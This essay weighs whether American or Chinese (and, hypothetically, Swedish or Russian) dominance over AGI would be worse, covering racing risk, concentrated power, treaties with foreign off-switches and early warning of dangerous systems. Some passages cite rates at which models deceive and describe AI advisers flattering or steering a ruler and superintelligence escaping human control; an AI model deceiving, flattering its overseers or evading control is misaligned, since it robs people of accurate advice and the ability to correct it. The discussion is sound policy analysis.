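In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a person who is neither American nor Chinese asks why AGI loyal to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) should be worse than AGI loyal to the US government (USG). Brazilians comparing Sweden and Russia are in the same position.

The most detailed sceptical answer is *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a post from June 2026. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power could make it more careful, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten its rule. The post points out that China refused to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even after the United States lifted a ban on selling them, and that the Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. It adds that private AI investment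 in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

These facts are weak evidence of caution. China may have refused the chips because it wants to make its own, and American export controls may have discouraged investors. The argument also applies only to AI that might disobey. A party that fears losing power has a strong reason to stop a disobedient system, but an equally strong reason to build an obedient one and use it against its critics. Someone who distrusts the party could therefore worry less about loss of control and more about tyranny.

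Several replies to the original question concern openness. One is that the Chinese government could more easily hide accidents, just as it suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. The June post accepts that a Chinese engineer who discovered a dangerous system would have to tell the party and hope it listened, whereas an American could go to a newspaper. Other replies mention America's courts, charities and larger community of AI safety researchers. China's safety researchers are less prominent, and one participant suspects that much of their work is about factual errors and politically unacceptable answers.

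Another worry is that Chinese models learn to deceive because the government makes developers censor them. The June post found no good evidence for this. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 was deceptive 14.5% of the time, and two openly available OpenAI models were deceptive about 47% and 59% of the time. Anthropic's figures measure how often a model agrees to help with something harmful, which an honest model can still do, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

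People also disagree about which country would share the wealth more fairly. One participant in the earlier discussion expects China to, because wages in the United States have lagged behind productivity for decades. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that Americans could vote for a very different economic system if AI took their jobs. The possibility of such a vote is one of the better arguments for a democracy, but it depends on timing. If a country holds elections every four years and the decisive period lasts one year, the chance of an election during that period is only one in four.

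*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* predicts that ordinary people would live fairly well under a dominant China, because a government nobody could overthrow would have less need to police speech and a superintelligence could prevent economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But it acknowledges that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and it favors an American lead, mainly on the grounds that open societies are better at discovering and correcting moral mistakes. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal, which suggests that the system of government matters more than the culture.

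The essay gives little weight to the persecution of minorities in the far future, partly because the government might have assimilated them by then. This is hard to accept as a hopeful outcome, since the persecution would end only because the minorities no longer existed as separate peoples. The essay says that anyone who values diversity or rights for their own sake should expect a much worse future than it predicts.

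Readers also disagree about whose values are more dangerous. One worries about Western believers in eternal punishment. Another cites, in response, a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently supported punishing some people with unbearable pain forever. Online surveys are unreliable on such strange questions, but if even a tenth of people hold this view, a randomly chosen ruler of either nationality would be a serious risk.

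### How much a preference should count

People can prefer one winner without thinking that it should race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Swedish victory has an 80% chance of turning out well and a Russian one 40%, provided the winner keeps control of its AI. If neither country races, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 10% risk of losing control. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If Sweden races, its chance of winning rises to 75%, and the chance of a good outcome becomes 70% multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps control. Racing helps only if the risk of losing control stays below about 23%.

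Someone who thinks a Russian victory has a 70% chance of turning out well should be less willing to race, and should do so only if the risk stays below about 13%. How much danger a country should accept to win therefore depends on one's view of the winners' values, but preferring Sweden does not justify every risk.

According to one reply in the discussion of American and Chinese AGI, people rarely get to choose between AGI in one country and AGI in the other. They are more likely to affect whether the second country gets it three to six months after the first or six to twelve. The values of both countries, and the relations between them, would then matter.

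Sweden and Russia are about 7.4 points apart on the 2024 Democracy Index, a clearer contrast than the United States and China, which are about 5.7 points apart. Not all doubts about American leadership therefore apply to Sweden, although Swedish voters would be just as remote as American voters from the foreigners their country ruled.

### Whether a ruler would become more generous

All these comparisons assume that the winner's values stay roughly as they are. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that they would probably improve, even if one person ruled the world. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The main steps are:

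1. Most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm.
2. Rulers have done most of their harm because they wanted other people's labour or land, feared for their lives, or believed false reports.
3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
4. He would have decades or centuries to think, with an honest adviser and with critics who could not threaten him.
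5. His slight goodwill would therefore probably grow into real generosity.

Herd gives this kind of rule a 90–99% chance of turning out well and a 1–10% chance of turning out very badly, mainly because a truly cruel person might win. He stresses that he is very uncertain, and he would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better.

Herd uses a Soviet example to show how false information causes harm. In the late 1950s, the party chief of Ryazan promised to triple his region's meat production. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed, and he then killed himself. An honest superintelligence could have told the Soviet leader that the promise was impossible. Herd also argues that Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when they were short of money, but he says he learned this only from asking AI models, so it adds little to his case.

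The second step is the weakest because it leaves out the totalitarian rulers Caplan studied. They used most of their brutality to remake their subjects, and being safe themselves would not remove that aim.

The Belgian king Leopold II is a useful test because he ruled two countries at once and wanted money in both. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and the country's institutions could stop him. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally until 1908, no institutions could, and his agents used murder, mutilation and hostage-taking to make people collect rubber. Herd answers that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need the rubber. That would remove one motive for cruelty, but also a motive to keep people alive and healthy.

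Even a well-meaning ruler might reason poorly about moral questions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that he could be surrounded by people who depend on him and AI systems that flatter him. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking. But the ruler might have chosen a flattering AI adviser years earlier, before it was superintelligent, because he liked its answers.

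An honest AI adviser could influence a ruler's decisions by choosing what to emphasise. Suppose a Swedish or Russian ruler asks whether Brazil should govern itself. One adviser starts with what Brazilians want, another with how to prevent the most suffering, and a third with what would make the ruler happiest. All three could tell the truth and still persuade the ruler to adopt different policies. The outcome might depend more on the people who trained the adviser than on the ruler.

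More time to think doesn't guarantee a better result either. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of making a change that leads to lasting generosity, and a 3% chance of making one that fixes his present views forever, such as ordering his adviser never to question them. If whichever change happens first is permanent, he has a 25% chance of ending up generous, however long he lives. Herd thinks people rarely choose to stop themselves from changing their minds. If he is right, the 3% figure should be much lower, but nobody has measured either chance.

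Whether it matters which country wins depends partly on whether people who thought carefully for long enough would agree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement and bargaining between people with different values than from full agreement. A single ruler would have nobody to bargain with. Forethought's essay on moral diversity estimates that most of the benefit of sharing power equally among people who disagree comes from increasing their number from one to between 10 and 100. Sweden's parliament has 349 members, so a Swedish victory would start with an advantage if parliament really controlled the AI. But the estimate assumes that the people sharing power differ as much as people chosen at random from the whole world, and Swedish politicians are much more alike.

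If Herd is right, a Swedish and a Russian ruler might end up with similar values, and the difference between them would matter mostly in the early years. Otherwise, the winner's starting values could shape the world for as long as that ruler held power.

### Changing the winners

Small changes to the thought experiment show which advantages belong to Sweden and which belong to the institutions it has now.

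| Change | Differences that remain | Differences that mostly disappear |
|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes Sweden | Sweden's size, its lack of nuclear weapons, and other countries' trust at first | Elections, independent courts and rights |
| Other countries can switch off Russia's AI | How each government treats its own citizens | Much of the danger to foreigners |
| Neither country can control its AI | The chance of an early warning | The winner's values |

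In the first case, an AI-enabled coup leaves Sweden with an unelected ruler. Brazilians would know less about him than about Russia's president, and he might be worse. By Herd's own reasoning, he would be most dangerous at the start, while he still feared that other Swedes would overthrow him. He might also keep parliament open so that foreign governments kept trusting Sweden. If those governments discovered the coup early, they could pressure him more safely than they could pressure Russia, because he would have no nuclear weapons.

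A treaty might make a Russian victory safer, but a promise alone would do little. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and Ukraine could not enforce the promise. A treaty would help much more if it put Russia's AI computers under foreign guard and gave several countries the power to switch them off. People in a third country such as Brazil might then be safer if Russia won than if Sweden won and no other country could check it. Russians would gain much less unless the treaty also limited what their government could do to them.

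Trusting Sweden could even leave people worse protected. Other governments would demand inspections and an off-switch from Russia, but might accept mere assurances from Sweden. If Sweden's government later changed, they would have neither safeguard.

If neither country could control its AI, the system's aims would matter far more than which country built it. Before that point, a country's institutions could still help people notice the danger and stop. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after radiation had set off an alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden. A Swedish laboratory with a dangerous AI system would find it harder to keep such a secret, because its employees could talk to journalists and its government would have to answer questions in parliament. But a warning would help only if it came while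 people could still switch the system off.
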